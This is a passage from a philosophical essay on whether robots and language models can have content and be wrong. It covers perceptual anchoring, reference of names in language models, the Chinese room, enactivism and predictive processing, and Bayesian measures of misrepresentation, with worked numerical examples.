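Around 2000, the roboticists Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti named the practical version of this question *perceptual anchoring*. A robot's planner uses symbols such as "apple-1", while its vision system produces measurements. Anchoring is creating and maintaining the link between a symbol and the measurements of the physical object it stands for.

The planner describes apple-1 as red and small. The vision system reports *percepts*, each with numbers for things like hue and width, and a table determines which numbers count as "red" or "small". An *anchor* connects the symbol, the current percept and an estimate of the object's measurable properties. The robot maintains it with three operations:

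1. *Find* searches for a percept that fits the description and creates the anchor.
2. *Track* updates the anchor while the object stays in view.
3. *Reacquire* predicts how an object that went out of view should look now, and searches for a percept that fits the prediction.

On Tuesday, after the swap, the robot runs Reacquire. B fits the prediction perfectly, so the robot links apple-1 to B. The procedure has worked as designed, because it only looks for an object that matches the prediction. But the anchor is wrong by Coradeschi and Saffiotti's definition, which requires the symbol and the measurements to concern the same object.

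### Two detections and two tracks

With several similar things in view, a tracker has to decide which new detection belongs to which existing track. Engineers call this *data association*.

Suppose apple A weighs 180 grams and apple B weighs 150 grams, but they look the same. The robot has weighed both and stored the weights in track 1 for A and track 2 for B. The apples then roll along a tray, and a camera watches from the side, so that one can pass in front of the other. The tracker predicts that A will be at 50 cm and B at 54 cm. A hand blocks the camera for a moment, and the next image has detections at 53 and 60 cm. The tracker computes the squared error of each possible match:

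| | Detection at 53 cm | Detection at 60 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 (A, predicted at 50 cm) | 9 | 100 |
| Track 2 (B, predicted at 54 cm) | 1 | 36 |

Matching track 1 to the detection at 53 cm and track 2 to the one at 60 cm gives a total error of 9 + 36 = 45. The reverse match gives 100 + 1 = 101, so a tracker that minimises the total error chooses the first. But A rolled past B behind the hand, so A is at 60 cm and B is at 53 cm.

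Track 1 now records a 180-gram apple at 53 cm. If the track is about A, the apple it started with, the weight is right and the position is wrong. If it is about B, the apple now being measured, the position is right and the weight is wrong. In either case, the general claim that there is an apple at 53 cm and another at 60 cm is true.

(A cruder tracker that took the smallest single error first would have matched track 2 with 53 cm and got the right answer by luck.)

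The tracker can also compute how confident it should be. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and both matches were equally likely beforehand, the chosen match is about 5.8 times as probable as the other:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{101-45}{2\times 4^2}\right)=e^{1.75}\approx 5.8$$

The wrong match therefore gets a probability of 85 per cent. Some trackers average the detections, weighted by these probabilities, which would put track 1 at about 54 cm, where there is no apple. Others keep both matches open until new evidence favours one. Here, lifting the apple at 53 cm would show which match is right, because it weighs 150 grams, not 180. If the apples weighed the same, lifting it wouldn't help.

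Engineers who test trackers call these mistakes *identity switches*. They count them by comparing the tracker's output with a record, usually made by people, of which object was which in every frame, rather than by checking whether the tracker's later predictions came true.

### Names in language models

A name can connect a thinker to someone she has never seen or tracked. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives the example of Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence says that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete, but Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though Gödel is the one who fits the description. Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history. If ants happened to trace the same letters in sand, their marks would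 not refer to anyone, because they would have no such history.

A language model trained on that sentence receives the name with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's isolation from the world is no special obstacle to its words referring. Reference depends instead on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, which they leave open.

Kripke's own account, however, requires a speaker to intend to keep a name's existing reference. He said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) cite this example in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* and argue that models can't have the required intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can be minimal, since young children use names without any thoughts about speech communities.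 But they have no proof that models have even minimal intentions.

History alone also leaves too many candidates for what a word refers to. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that the history of the word "water" leads back to oxygen just as it does to water. Any history that leads to Peano also leads to Peano's face, so something besides history must make the name "Peano" refer to the man.

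Cappelen and Dever do without intentions. Adapting an idea from Evans, they hold that a name used by a system denotes the dominant causal source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model has a single vector for the name, so either no source is dominant or the model refers to the famous boxer even when it tells a bank customer named Muhammad his credit score. This objection is less damaging than it looks because, as Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, a model may start from one vector for the name, but current models compute a new one for each occurrence based on the surrounding words. The boxer and the customer can therefore have different representations if the context distinguishes them.

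Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, suggests that design can replace intention. People are free to rename things, so they need to intend to keep a name's old use. Engineers build models to continue the uses in their training data, and he thinks this secures reference just as well. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, had called Koch's argument needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer?*, a 2025 draft, moves even further from Kripke. It denies that a model's names belong to human chains of use at all, and derives their meaning from the programmers' intention that the model produce true answers.

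### Names that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that a model's words can refer the way a photocopy's words do, by inheriting reference from the original. They also describe a case this doesn't cover, in which they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a new name for that person, and state true facts using only the new name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet for the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take Starlight to be Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name has no earlier uses to inherit its reference from.

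They consider four places where human intentions might enter, and have doubts about each:

- *Preference training.* Models without it could probably do the task too.
- *The creators' intentions.* One team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's words referred.
- *The user's intentions.* The same prompt might come from a random generator.
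- *The reader's interpretation.* They find this the most promising, but a reader can interpret marks made by the wind just as easily.

They think the simplest explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. On the view that a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, this is evidence that models have intentions.

A model will call a user's aardvark Napoleon if she asks it to. This example also counts against Koch, who relies on a model's inability to depart from earlier uses of a name.

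The clues about "Marion Starlight" don't fit one man neatly, which counts against the simpler explanation that the name stands for whoever fits them. The best-known pamphlet for the third estate was by Sieyès, who survived the Revolution, while Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and died with Robespierre. If the name refers to Robespierre in particular, it may be because a state inside the model that carried information about Robespierre produced the clues. Researchers could look for such a state and change it to see whether the clues change too. Without that kind of evidence, it is uncertain whether the name referred to anyone in particular before a reader made a guess.

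Stone and Stojnić argue that words can have meaning without a speaker's intentions, contrary to what much of this dispute assumes. Someone who says "bat" when she meant to say "racket" has still said "bat". In their view, which word a person or chatbot has used depends on the stored item that produced it and on that item's history. They don't claim that a chatbot itself means anything by its words.

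One of their examples is much like the swapped apples. A doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means Mary, but she and Jane have swapped rooms without his knowledge. The nurse gives the medication to Jane and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the doctor's words were about Jane, although he meant Mary. A hospital chatbot trained last year and using yesterday's room list could make the same mistake. Its instruction would be about Jane if it wrote "the patient in Room 9", but writing "Mary" would make it about Mary, wherever she was, because the name's history connects it to her.

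## Whether content needs consciousness, a living body or an interpreter

Suppose a robot has learned to predict what its camera, gripper and battery gauge will register next. In dim light, it faces a red lamp, predicts the cool skin and 180-gram weight of an apple, and closes its gripper on hot glass. Its predictions have failed. On theories that derive content from functions or structural resemblance, the robot can also count as wrong about the lamp. Some philosophers deny this because they think content requires something the robot lacks, such as consciousness or a living body. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, thinks content requires no special inner ingredient.

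The difference between being wrong and being unsuccessful is clearest if the power fails just before the robot's gripper touches the lamp, when no prediction about touch has failed yet. If the robot was wrong about the lamp, it was wrong already, but if it could only be unsuccessful, its movement has simply stopped halfway.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a badly burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the claim that a program like this literally understands the story.

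Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room. He receives three batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape and returning others. The people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and they call the symbols he returns "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

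The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises. The first is that if the right program is enough for understanding, some program would make anything that ran it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese. The conclusion is that no program is enough for understanding.

Learning by prediction doesn't obviously escape this argument. Searle says that all the man knows about the Chinese symbols is that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Li and Zhang's machine learns rules of the same form about its lights. If the man worked out the rules himself instead of reading them in a book, he would get better at predicting the next symbol, but he presumably still wouldn't know that one of the symbols stood for hamburgers.

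According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve equations that help us catch a ball, though we couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole asks what would happen if the people outside asked personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance isn't evidence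 that nobody does. This weakens Searle's argument but gives no positive reason to think the system understands.

The *robot reply* puts the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle notes that this concedes his main point, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of his symbols come from the camera and others move the arms, but he doesn't know this and follows the rules as before. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program". On this view, the robot that grips the lamp isn't wrong about anything, and its grasp counts as a failure only because its owner wanted an apple.

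The best reply is that the man's ignorance doesn't matter if content depends on how the robot's states are connected to the world. A neuron in the visual cortex doesn't know that it responds to edges, and theories that base content on causes or functions don't require it to. They also allow a state to refer to something without anyone understanding it, as Coelho Mollo and Millière stress in their 2026 defence of reference in language models.

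Searle could answer that this isn't the kind of intentionality he meant. He attributes the kind he meant to the causal powers of brains, and allows that Martians made of other materials might have it too. But he never specifies which powers produce it, so we can't examine the robot to find out whether it has them.

### Content that comes from experience

Searle later tied understanding closely to consciousness. Angela Mendelovici, David Bourget and Uriah Kriegel hold that consciousness is the source of intentionality, a view called *phenomenal intentionality*. They begin with familiar cases, such as seeing a blue cup or thinking that 2 + 2 = 4. In a reply to Piccinini, Mendelovici says the "hard" problem is to explain the aboutness we notice in these cases. Explaining the representations that brain scientists describe is, for her, one of the "easy" problems, and solving it may not solve the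 hard one.

Mendelovici and Bourget think that a theory of intentionality must identify something that is enough to produce aboutness, and must assign the right contents. They think colour is a difficulty for theories on which a state represents what it tracks. When someone sees a blue cup, her visual system tracks something like the cup's tendency to reflect some wavelengths of light more than others, but the cup just looks blue to her. If content comes from the experience, there is no such mismatch between what her state represents and how the cup looks.

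Piccinini objects that much intentionality is unconscious. Someone in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and people can have desires and fears they aren't aware of. Some defenders of phenomenal intentionality reply that unconscious states have experiences of their own. Others reply that these states get their content from actual or merely possible conscious states. On Kriegel's version, an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to it, and that content originates in the interpreter's experience. Mendelovici accepts that ordinary unconscious beliefs have something like derived content, but she thinks that other unconscious states, such as those scientists find in early vision, are "representations" only in the scientists' sense.

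If the robot has no experiences, its state can at most be a representation in this weaker sense. Mendelovici holds that a state can have features such as the possibility of misrepresentation without having intentionality, so the robot's state might still misrepresent the lamp. It would then be wrong in the same sense as a brain state that scientists call wrong, but it wouldn't be about the lamp in the way the woman's experience is. Piccinini thinks that conscious and unconscious states share the ability to be directed at something false, and that explaining this ability is progress on intentionality itself. This shared ability may be enough to answer the narrower question of whether a machine can be in error.

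On this view, current systems could have original content only if they are conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that computation may not be enough for consciousness, which probably depends on being alive. If Seth and the phenomenal intentionalists are both right, no current AI system has original content, however well it predicts. But someone who accepts phenomenal intentionality and thinks that a video model has experiences could conclude that the model does have original content. There is no generally accepted test for machine consciousness, so phenomenal intentionality gives little practical help in deciding which machines have content.

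### Staying alive and being right

*Enactivists* think of cognition as something a whole organism does in its surroundings, rather than as the processing of representations inside its head. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that the most basic minds are directed at things but have no content. Natural selection can explain why a frog targets flies, but in their view this doesn't show that anything in the frog represents a fly as being there, in a way that could be true or false. They think such content arises only with social practices, especially language, in which people hold one another to standards of correctness. On this view, the robot's grasp would be a failed action that involved no false state.

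One reply is that perceptual error doesn't seem to depend on language. Pigeons trained to judge the lengths of lines are misled by the Müller-Lyer figure, much as people are. Hutto and Myin can say that the pigeon merely responds unsuitably. But if the same misjudgement affected several responses, such as pecking one key for "long" and choosing the shorter of two lines, the simplest explanation would be that some state in the pigeon registers the line as longer than it is.

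Other enactivists ask what would make anything matter to a machine. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) starts from two design principles that Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed in 2009. The first is *autonomy*, which means that the system consists of processes that depend on one another to keep going, as in a living cell. The second is *adaptivity*, which means that the system regulates its interactions with its surroundings to avoid conditions that would destroy it. A bacterium does this when it swims towards chemicals it can use and away from ones that harm it. Its movements can be good or bad by a standard that comes from the bacterium rather than from an observer.

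Such machines have proved difficult to build, so some researchers aim instead for *sensorimotor autonomy*, in which patterns of behaviour sustain themselves as habits do. The apple robot probably has neither kind of autonomy, so nothing is good or bad for it, and its grasp can fail only by its owner's standards.

A robot that maintained itself could fail by its own standards, but failing in that way wouldn't make it wrong about the lamp. Suppose the lamp recharges the robot through a solar panel. Reaching for the lamp then helps keep the robot running, so the movement succeeds by the standard of survival even though the robot predicted an apple. A robot that can't move might correctly detect an approaching fire and gain nothing from it. Survival provides a standard for actions, but accuracy seems to need a different one. An enactivist who accepts this could say that observers supply the standard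 of accuracy when they call the robot's prediction of an apple a mistake.

*The Problem of Meaning* also raises a difficulty for the idea that prediction alone produces meaning. It uses the free energy principle, a mathematical framework in which living things act to stay in the states they expect to be in. The same mathematics can describe two swinging pendulums as inferring each other's hidden states, and it also applies to a Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed. If a pendulum counts as a predictor in this sense, being a predictor isn't much evidence of having meaningful states. *The Problem of Meaning* therefore distinguishes "mere" active inference from the adaptive kind, in which a system selects actions by their expected results and can change its relation to its surroundings. Critics object that the mathematics assumes symmetrical influence between a system and its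 environment, whereas a living agent regulates that influence. *The Problem of Meaning* concedes that no one has yet built a formal model that settles the matter.

### A predictive robot taken apart

Around 1990 Rodney Brooks built robots that were meant to work without representations. In one called Allen, one layer of control kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it to explore distant places. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model". But Müller, writing in 2007, argues that these robots had about as much representation as other AI systems and differed from them in having no central controller. A later robot, Toto, built a graph of the places it had been and tracked its own position on it, which sounds very much like using a map. Müller considers Brooks's approach promising for intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones.

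A predictive robot is a harder case for someone who rejects representations, because it contains a generative model. Facchin, in *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, examines one part by part and concludes that none of the parts represents anything. The robot's network, which Simon Bovet designed, has a small subnetwork for each sense and one for the motors. Each subnetwork has five groups of units:

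1. The *current* group registers the present state of a sensor or motor.
2. The *delayed* group registers its state a moment earlier.
3. The *change* group computes the difference between the two.
4. The *expected* group holds a prediction based on signals from the other subnetworks.
5. The *mismatch* group computes the difference between the expected and current states, which is the prediction error, and sends it to the expected groups of the other subnetworks.

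The network learns only the connections between subnetworks, and it gets no outside feedback on how well it has done. When a change in one sense coincides with a state in another, the corresponding connection gets stronger. In the simplest rule of this kind, called *Hebbian* learning, the increase is the change times the state times a learning rate. For example, if the battery level rises by 0.2 while a signal is at 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.1, the connection grows by 0.018.

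Bovet used the network to imitate a female cricket turning towards a male's song. When she turns, the scene sweeps across her eyes, which would normally trigger a reflex that turns her back. She has to predict the sweep to suppress the reflex. Bovet's robot had vision, motors, a battery gauge and light sensors in place of hearing, and he used a light source in place of the song. During training, the robot's battery level rose whenever it reached the light source.

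After training, Bovet raised the expected battery level above the actual one. In the robot's experience, a rising battery level had coincided with a strong signal from the source, so the mismatch led the network to predict a strong signal. That signal was absent, and this second mismatch spread to vision and the motors. The expected motor state directly drives the wheels, so the robot moved towards the source until it received the predicted signals.

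Bovet then added noise to the motors, which made the robot swerve. Without the connections between motors and vision, the robot couldn't predict how the scene would sweep past. The reflex kept turning it back, so it zigzagged and often failed to reach the source. With the connections in place, it got there quickly.

Facchin accepts for the sake of argument his opponents' theory that content comes from a structural resemblance the system exploits. A system can exploit its resemblance to something only if that thing matters to the system's function. Facchin argues that the activity patterns in Bovet's network fail this test because Bovet designed the units to match sensor and motor states, such as the brightness of a pixel, and described his robots as having no particular task. Facchin also denies that Hebbian learning can give the patterns a new function, because it strengthens connections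 without selecting among alternatives. So if the patterns represent anything, they represent the state of the robot's own sensors and motors.

The connections also fail as representations because each one contributes to many learned regularities, whereas structural resemblance pairs each part of a representation with one part of the world. If a connection stood for two things, it would stand for "this or that", which brings back the disjunction problem. Facchin concludes that the network has practical mastery of how movement changes its sensations, but represents nothing.

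If the apple robot worked the same way, it would have expected certain signals from its gripper and failed to get them, without being wrong about the lamp. Facchin also supports this verdict by pointing to illusions, which supporters of predictive processing describe as "optimal percepts", the best results available from the input and the system's prior assumptions. A system that produces an illusion is therefore working properly, and Facchin infers that its function can't be to match the outside world.

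I don't think this inference works. A jury's function is to reach true verdicts, even though a jury that weighs the evidence perfectly may convict an innocent person. A system can likewise do everything right and end up in a false state because the evidence was misleading.

Defenders of structural representation can also question how Facchin assigns functions. An engineer may describe a brake as pressing pads against a disc, but the brake's function is still to stop the car. Bovet's statement that his robots have no task is harder to answer, but it doesn't apply to a robot that researchers reward for putting apples in a bowl.

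They can answer the point about connections by saying that the resemblance lies in the whole space of activity patterns, with each pattern like a place on one map. Facchin replies that different patterns are different vehicles. Facchin also argues that the connections must be part of the representation, because making a network more accurate means changing them. But something can make a representation more accurate without being part of it, as a pen does when someone uses it to correct a map.

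Facchin concedes that he hasn't proved his conclusion for all predictive systems, and that researchers often find patterns in a network's hidden layers that match the structure of the outside domain. The Othello experiments also showed that changing such a pattern changes the network's predictions. Facchin's argument is strongest against systems that learn only to predict their input, because their functions may not extend beyond that input.

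Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, extend the attack to deep neural networks in general. Engineers often take a list of activations from a trained network, call it a representation of a picture, and use it for another task. Beckmann and colleagues reply that it is a representation *for the engineer*, and they are right that an engineer's ability to use the activations doesn't show that they mean anything to the network. They also object that the list belongs to one picture instead of standing for a general property, and that nobody can perfectly reconstruct the picture from it. But something can have content without allowing reconstruction, since the word "red" is about a colour although nobody could reconstruct an apple from it.

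### Predictable as a believer

Dennett thought that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. He called this the *intentional stance*, and he thought it was a mistake to look for a further inner fact that gives a state its content. He used a chess program to compare this stance with two others. We would take the *physical stance* if we calculated what happens in the program's circuits, and the *design stance* if we assumed that it works as its programmers intended. We take the intentional stance when we assume that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and predict that it will make a sensible move.

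On this view, the robot can be wrong about the lamp. If we say that it wants apples and thinks there is one on the shelf, we can predict where its arm will go, how wide its gripper will open and that it will turn towards the bowl afterwards. The power failure doesn't change this, because the same belief explains why the arm had started to move, so the robot was already wrong when it stopped.

But we could also say that the robot wants round red things and correctly thinks there is one on the shelf. We can test the two interpretations by watching what the robot does after it grips the lamp. If it lets go and searches elsewhere, the first interpretation predicts its behaviour better. If it carries the lamp to the bowl and goes back for more, the second does. When two interpretations fit equally well with everything a system does or would do, Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about which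 is right.

His best-known example of this is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. It also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which are the same size and weight. In New York, accepting a quarter-balboa is an error. If someone moves the unaltered machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, the same internal state is correct. Similarly, if the robot went to work for someone who collected small red lamps, its state might no longer be an error.

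Searle thinks this kind of theory implies that minds are everywhere. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats have beliefs, and Searle regards any theory with that consequence as refuted. Dennett accepts the consequence but says that a thermostat is a minimal case, since talk of its beliefs adds almost nothing to a description of how it works. Ned Block raised a different objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up what to say. We could predict its replies by treating it as a thoughtful speaker, but it seems to have no thoughts. A defender of Dennett can answer that the table of replies would be far too large to build, so any real machine that behaves this way must be organised differently inside. This answer may meet the objection for actual machines, but it makes inner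 organisation seem more important than Dennett's theory officially allows.

Prediction is central to Dennett's view, as it is to Li and Zhang's, but the predictions that matter to Dennett are an *interpreter's* predictions about the robot rather than the robot's own. The interpreter calls the robot's belief false because she knows that the thing on the shelf is a lamp.

David Chalmers adapts the intentional stance to language models in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He says a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had that belief, and he leaves open whether it has genuine beliefs or consciousness. In another 2025 paper, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he calls for methods that identify such attitudes from a system's mechanisms as well as its behaviour.

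With a language model, it can be hard to say who has the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a single running program can produce two characters with different knowledge and personalities, one who speaks only Chinese and one who speaks only English. If a model writes a dialogue between an astronomer and someone who thinks the Earth is flat, an interpreter can predict each speaker's lines by attributing different beliefs to them. The false belief then belongs to a character, and the model need not share it. The robot is easier to interpret because it has only one arm, and must either reach for the lamp or leave it alone.

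## Two measures of error in a generative model

The robot has only its input and its generative model, whereas an interpreter can see the lamp. The robot can compare its estimate with what its model implies, but not with the shelf itself. In 2018 Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy proposed that this internal comparison measures one kind of misrepresentation, and that a comparison with the outside world measures another. The same state can be accurate by one measure and inaccurate by the other.

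### Inferring a hidden cause

Suppose the robot's model allows for only two things on the shelf, an apple and a small red lamp. Before the robot looks, the model gives the apple a probability of 0.9 and the lamp 0.1. (These invented numbers are simpler than the earlier ones for the apple detector.) In dim light, each thing has a probability of 0.8 of producing a red, round look. Bayes' rule combines these numbers:

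$$p(h\mid e)=\frac{p(e\mid h)\,p(h)}{p(e)}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the cause and *e* is the evidence. The top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the apple and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the lamp. The bottom, *p(e)*, is the sum of the two, 0.80. The *posterior*, the probability after the evidence, is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9 for the apple. This is the same as before the look, because the evidence was equally likely under both hypotheses.

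The robot then touches the thing and registers warmth, which has a probability of 0.05 if the thing is an apple and 0.9 if it is a lamp. The new products are 0.045 and 0.09, which add up to 0.135, so the probability of an apple falls to 1/3. The *surprise* of an input is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The surprise of the touch is about 2.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 0.22 for the look.

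A machine can carry out Bayesian inference without storing any probabilities. Suppose the robot expects an apple to weigh 180 grams, with a standard deviation of 20, and its scale, which has a standard deviation of 10, reads 150. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best new estimate moves 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8 of the way towards the reading, to 180 − 0.8 × 30 = 156 grams. The calculation uses an estimate, a reading and two variances, but no probability. Wiese (2016), in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, uses a similar formula to warn against assuming that a brain must represent probabilities if it performs Bayesian inference.

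### Approximating the posterior

With two hypotheses, finding *p(e)* takes one addition. But a model with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion combinations to add up, and realistic models are much larger. *Variational inference* replaces the sum with a search. The system picks a simpler distribution, *q(h)*, and adjusts it until it is close to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

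$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(h)\,\|\,p(h\mid e)\big)=\sum_h q(h)\log\frac{q(h)}{p(h\mid e)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping the two distributions usually changes the result.

The formula contains the posterior, which is what the system couldn't compute in the first place. The way round this is an identity:

$$\mathrm{KL}+L=\log p(e),\qquad L=\sum_h q(h)\log\frac{p(e,h)}{q(h)}$$

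It follows from *p(e,h)* = *p(h|e)* *p(e)*, where *p(e,h)* is the probability of the evidence and the hypothesis together. Once the input has arrived, log *p(e)* is fixed, so anything that raises *L* lowers the divergence by the same amount. *L* contains only *q* and probabilities that the model supplies directly.

Suppose the robot has seen the red, round look and starts with *q* at 0.5 for the apple. Then *L* is −0.734 and the divergence is 0.511, and their sum is −0.223, the logarithm of 0.8. As *q* moves to 0.9, *L* rises to −0.223 and the divergence falls to zero. The quantity −*L* is called *free energy* and is never less than the surprise. Friston's *The free-energy principle* uses it as the basis for a theory of action, perception and learning.

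### A subjective and an objective measure

Hohwy had earlier tried to explain misperception by distinguishing short-term from long-term prediction error. If someone mistakes a dog for a sheep at dusk, that interpretation explains her present input well but makes her later predictions about dogs and sheep worse. Kiefer, in *Chapter 8*, a 2014 commentary on Hohwy's book *The Predictive Mind*, objected that some misperceptions never lead to a prediction error. He suggested counting an inference as a misperception if it raises the *risk* of future error. Hohwy liked the suggestion and admitted that, without something like it, we couldn't say what someone had misperceived until we knew the rest of her life.

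The 2018 proposal defines misrepresentation without relying on later errors. Its subjective measure is the divergence of *q(h)* from *p(h|e)*. If this is above zero, the system's estimate misrepresents the world as described by its own model. The objective measure is the divergence of *p(h|e)* from *c(h)*, the probabilities determined by the actual causes in the environment. An outside observer could in principle calculate this second divergence, but the system can't.

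The subjective measure is attractive because a system can't correct itself by a standard it can't access. Buckner goes further and bases content itself on an agent's ability to detect its own errors, much as Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya do.

However, a system that needs *q* because it can't compute the posterior can't compute the divergence from the posterior either. It can compute *L*, so when *L* rises from −0.734 to −0.5, the system can detect that its estimate has improved, but not how much divergence remains.

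Kiefer and Hohwy expect the subjective measure to track the objective one over time, because the world causes the input that trains the model. But a low divergence doesn't guarantee a good model. If a model's only hypothesis is "apple", both *q* and the posterior give it a probability of 1, whatever is on the shelf, and the divergence is always zero. The other part of the identity helps here, because training also changes the model so that it gives the actual input a higher probability, and a model with only the apple hypothesis will predict warm glass badly.

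### Matching the input is not enough

Kiefer and Hohwy considered an older measure that compares a model with its environment directly. Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, described a network of units that are each either on or off. The environment sets the "visible" units, and the network is free to use the rest, the "hidden" units, to capture regularities. Their measure of discrepancy is

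$$G=\sum_\alpha P(V_\alpha)\ln\frac{P(V_\alpha)}{P'(V_\alpha)}$$

*P* is the probability of each pattern on the visible units when the environment sets them, and *P′* is its probability when the network runs with no input. The learning rule reduces *G* by comparing how often two connected units are both on in each condition. If *G* reaches zero, Hinton and Sejnowski say that the network has a perfect model of its environment.

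Kiefer and Hohwy find this too limited, because two models with quite different hidden causes could produce the same patterns of input. Suppose a second robot's model of the shelf reverses the priors, giving the lamp 0.9 and the apple 0.1. Both models give the red, round look a probability of 0.8. If that is how often the look actually occurs, *G* is zero for both, even though the apple is the usual object in one model and the lamp in the other. Their predictions differ only when the robots can feel warmth, which the first model gives a probability of 0.135 and the second 0.815.

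Kiefer and Hohwy think such coincidences are very unlikely in real cases. That may be true of systems that move around and have several senses, but it is less plausible for a system that receives only pictures, since many things look alike.

Their subjective measure doesn't solve this problem. The second robot's posterior for the apple is 0.1, and if its *q* is also 0.1, its divergence is zero, like the first robot's. The measure concerns hypotheses about causes, as they wanted, but it compares two of the system's own distributions. Only the objective measure can show which robot has the better model.

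### When the measures disagree

Suppose the lamp is on the shelf, and the first robot has looked at it but not yet touched it. Its *q* assigns 0.9 to the apple, exactly matching its posterior, so the subjective measure is zero even though the object is a lamp.

Whether the objective measure reflects this depends on what *c* is. If *c* is how often each thing is there when the shelf looks that way, and the robot's priors are right, *c* is also 0.9 and 0.1. The objective measure is then zero too, even on the evening when the lamp is there. In a house where the lamp is on the shelf half the time, the objective measure would be 0.37. Kiefer and Hohwy present both as measures of *average* misrepresentation, and accept that even a very probable hypothesis is sometimes false.

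If *c* instead gave a probability of 1 to whatever is on the shelf that evening, it would give the apple 0, and the formula would divide by that 0. Every model that gave the apple any probability above 0 would then get the same infinite score, so the score couldn't be used to compare those models.

Reversing the two distributions avoids this. The divergence then reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability the state assigned to the truth, which statisticians call the *logarithmic score*. A lower score is better. If the robot assigns 0.9 to the apple and 0.1 to the lamp, and the lamp is there, its score is 2.303.

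The measures can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the robot's approximation overshoots, so that before the touch *q* gives the apple a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9. The subjective measure is then about 0.071, so the robot misrepresents by that standard. But if the thing is an apple, *q* scores 0.010 on the other measure, which is better than the exact posterior's 0.105.

| Probability given to the apple | Score if it is an apple | Score if it is the lamp | Average, if apples are there 90% of the time |
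|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (exact posterior) | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 (overconfident *q*) | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.470 |

The overconfident robot was lucky. Over many evenings its policy would do worse, because it performs so badly when the lamp is there. The subjective measure is informative about how well the robot used its evidence, which is different from how close it came to the truth on one occasion.

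Exact inference can even make the robot's estimate less accurate. If an apple feels warm because it has been lying near a radiator, the robot would correctly lower its probability for an apple from 0.9 to 1/3. Its score would worsen from 0.105 to 1.10, while the subjective measure would stay at zero.

### Accuracy that comes in degrees

A probability of 0.9 for an apple can be more or less accurate, but it isn't simply true or false. If a weather forecaster gives rain a 90 per cent chance and the day stays dry, her forecast wasn't false, but it was further from what happened than a forecast of 20 per cent would have been. A score can measure how much further.

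Some scores are unsuitable because they reward a robot for claiming more than its evidence supports. Suppose the penalty were the probability the robot had given to the wrong thing, and apples were there 90 per cent of the time. A robot that always gave the apple 0.9 would have an average penalty of 0.18 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while a robot that was always certain of the apple would average only 0.10.

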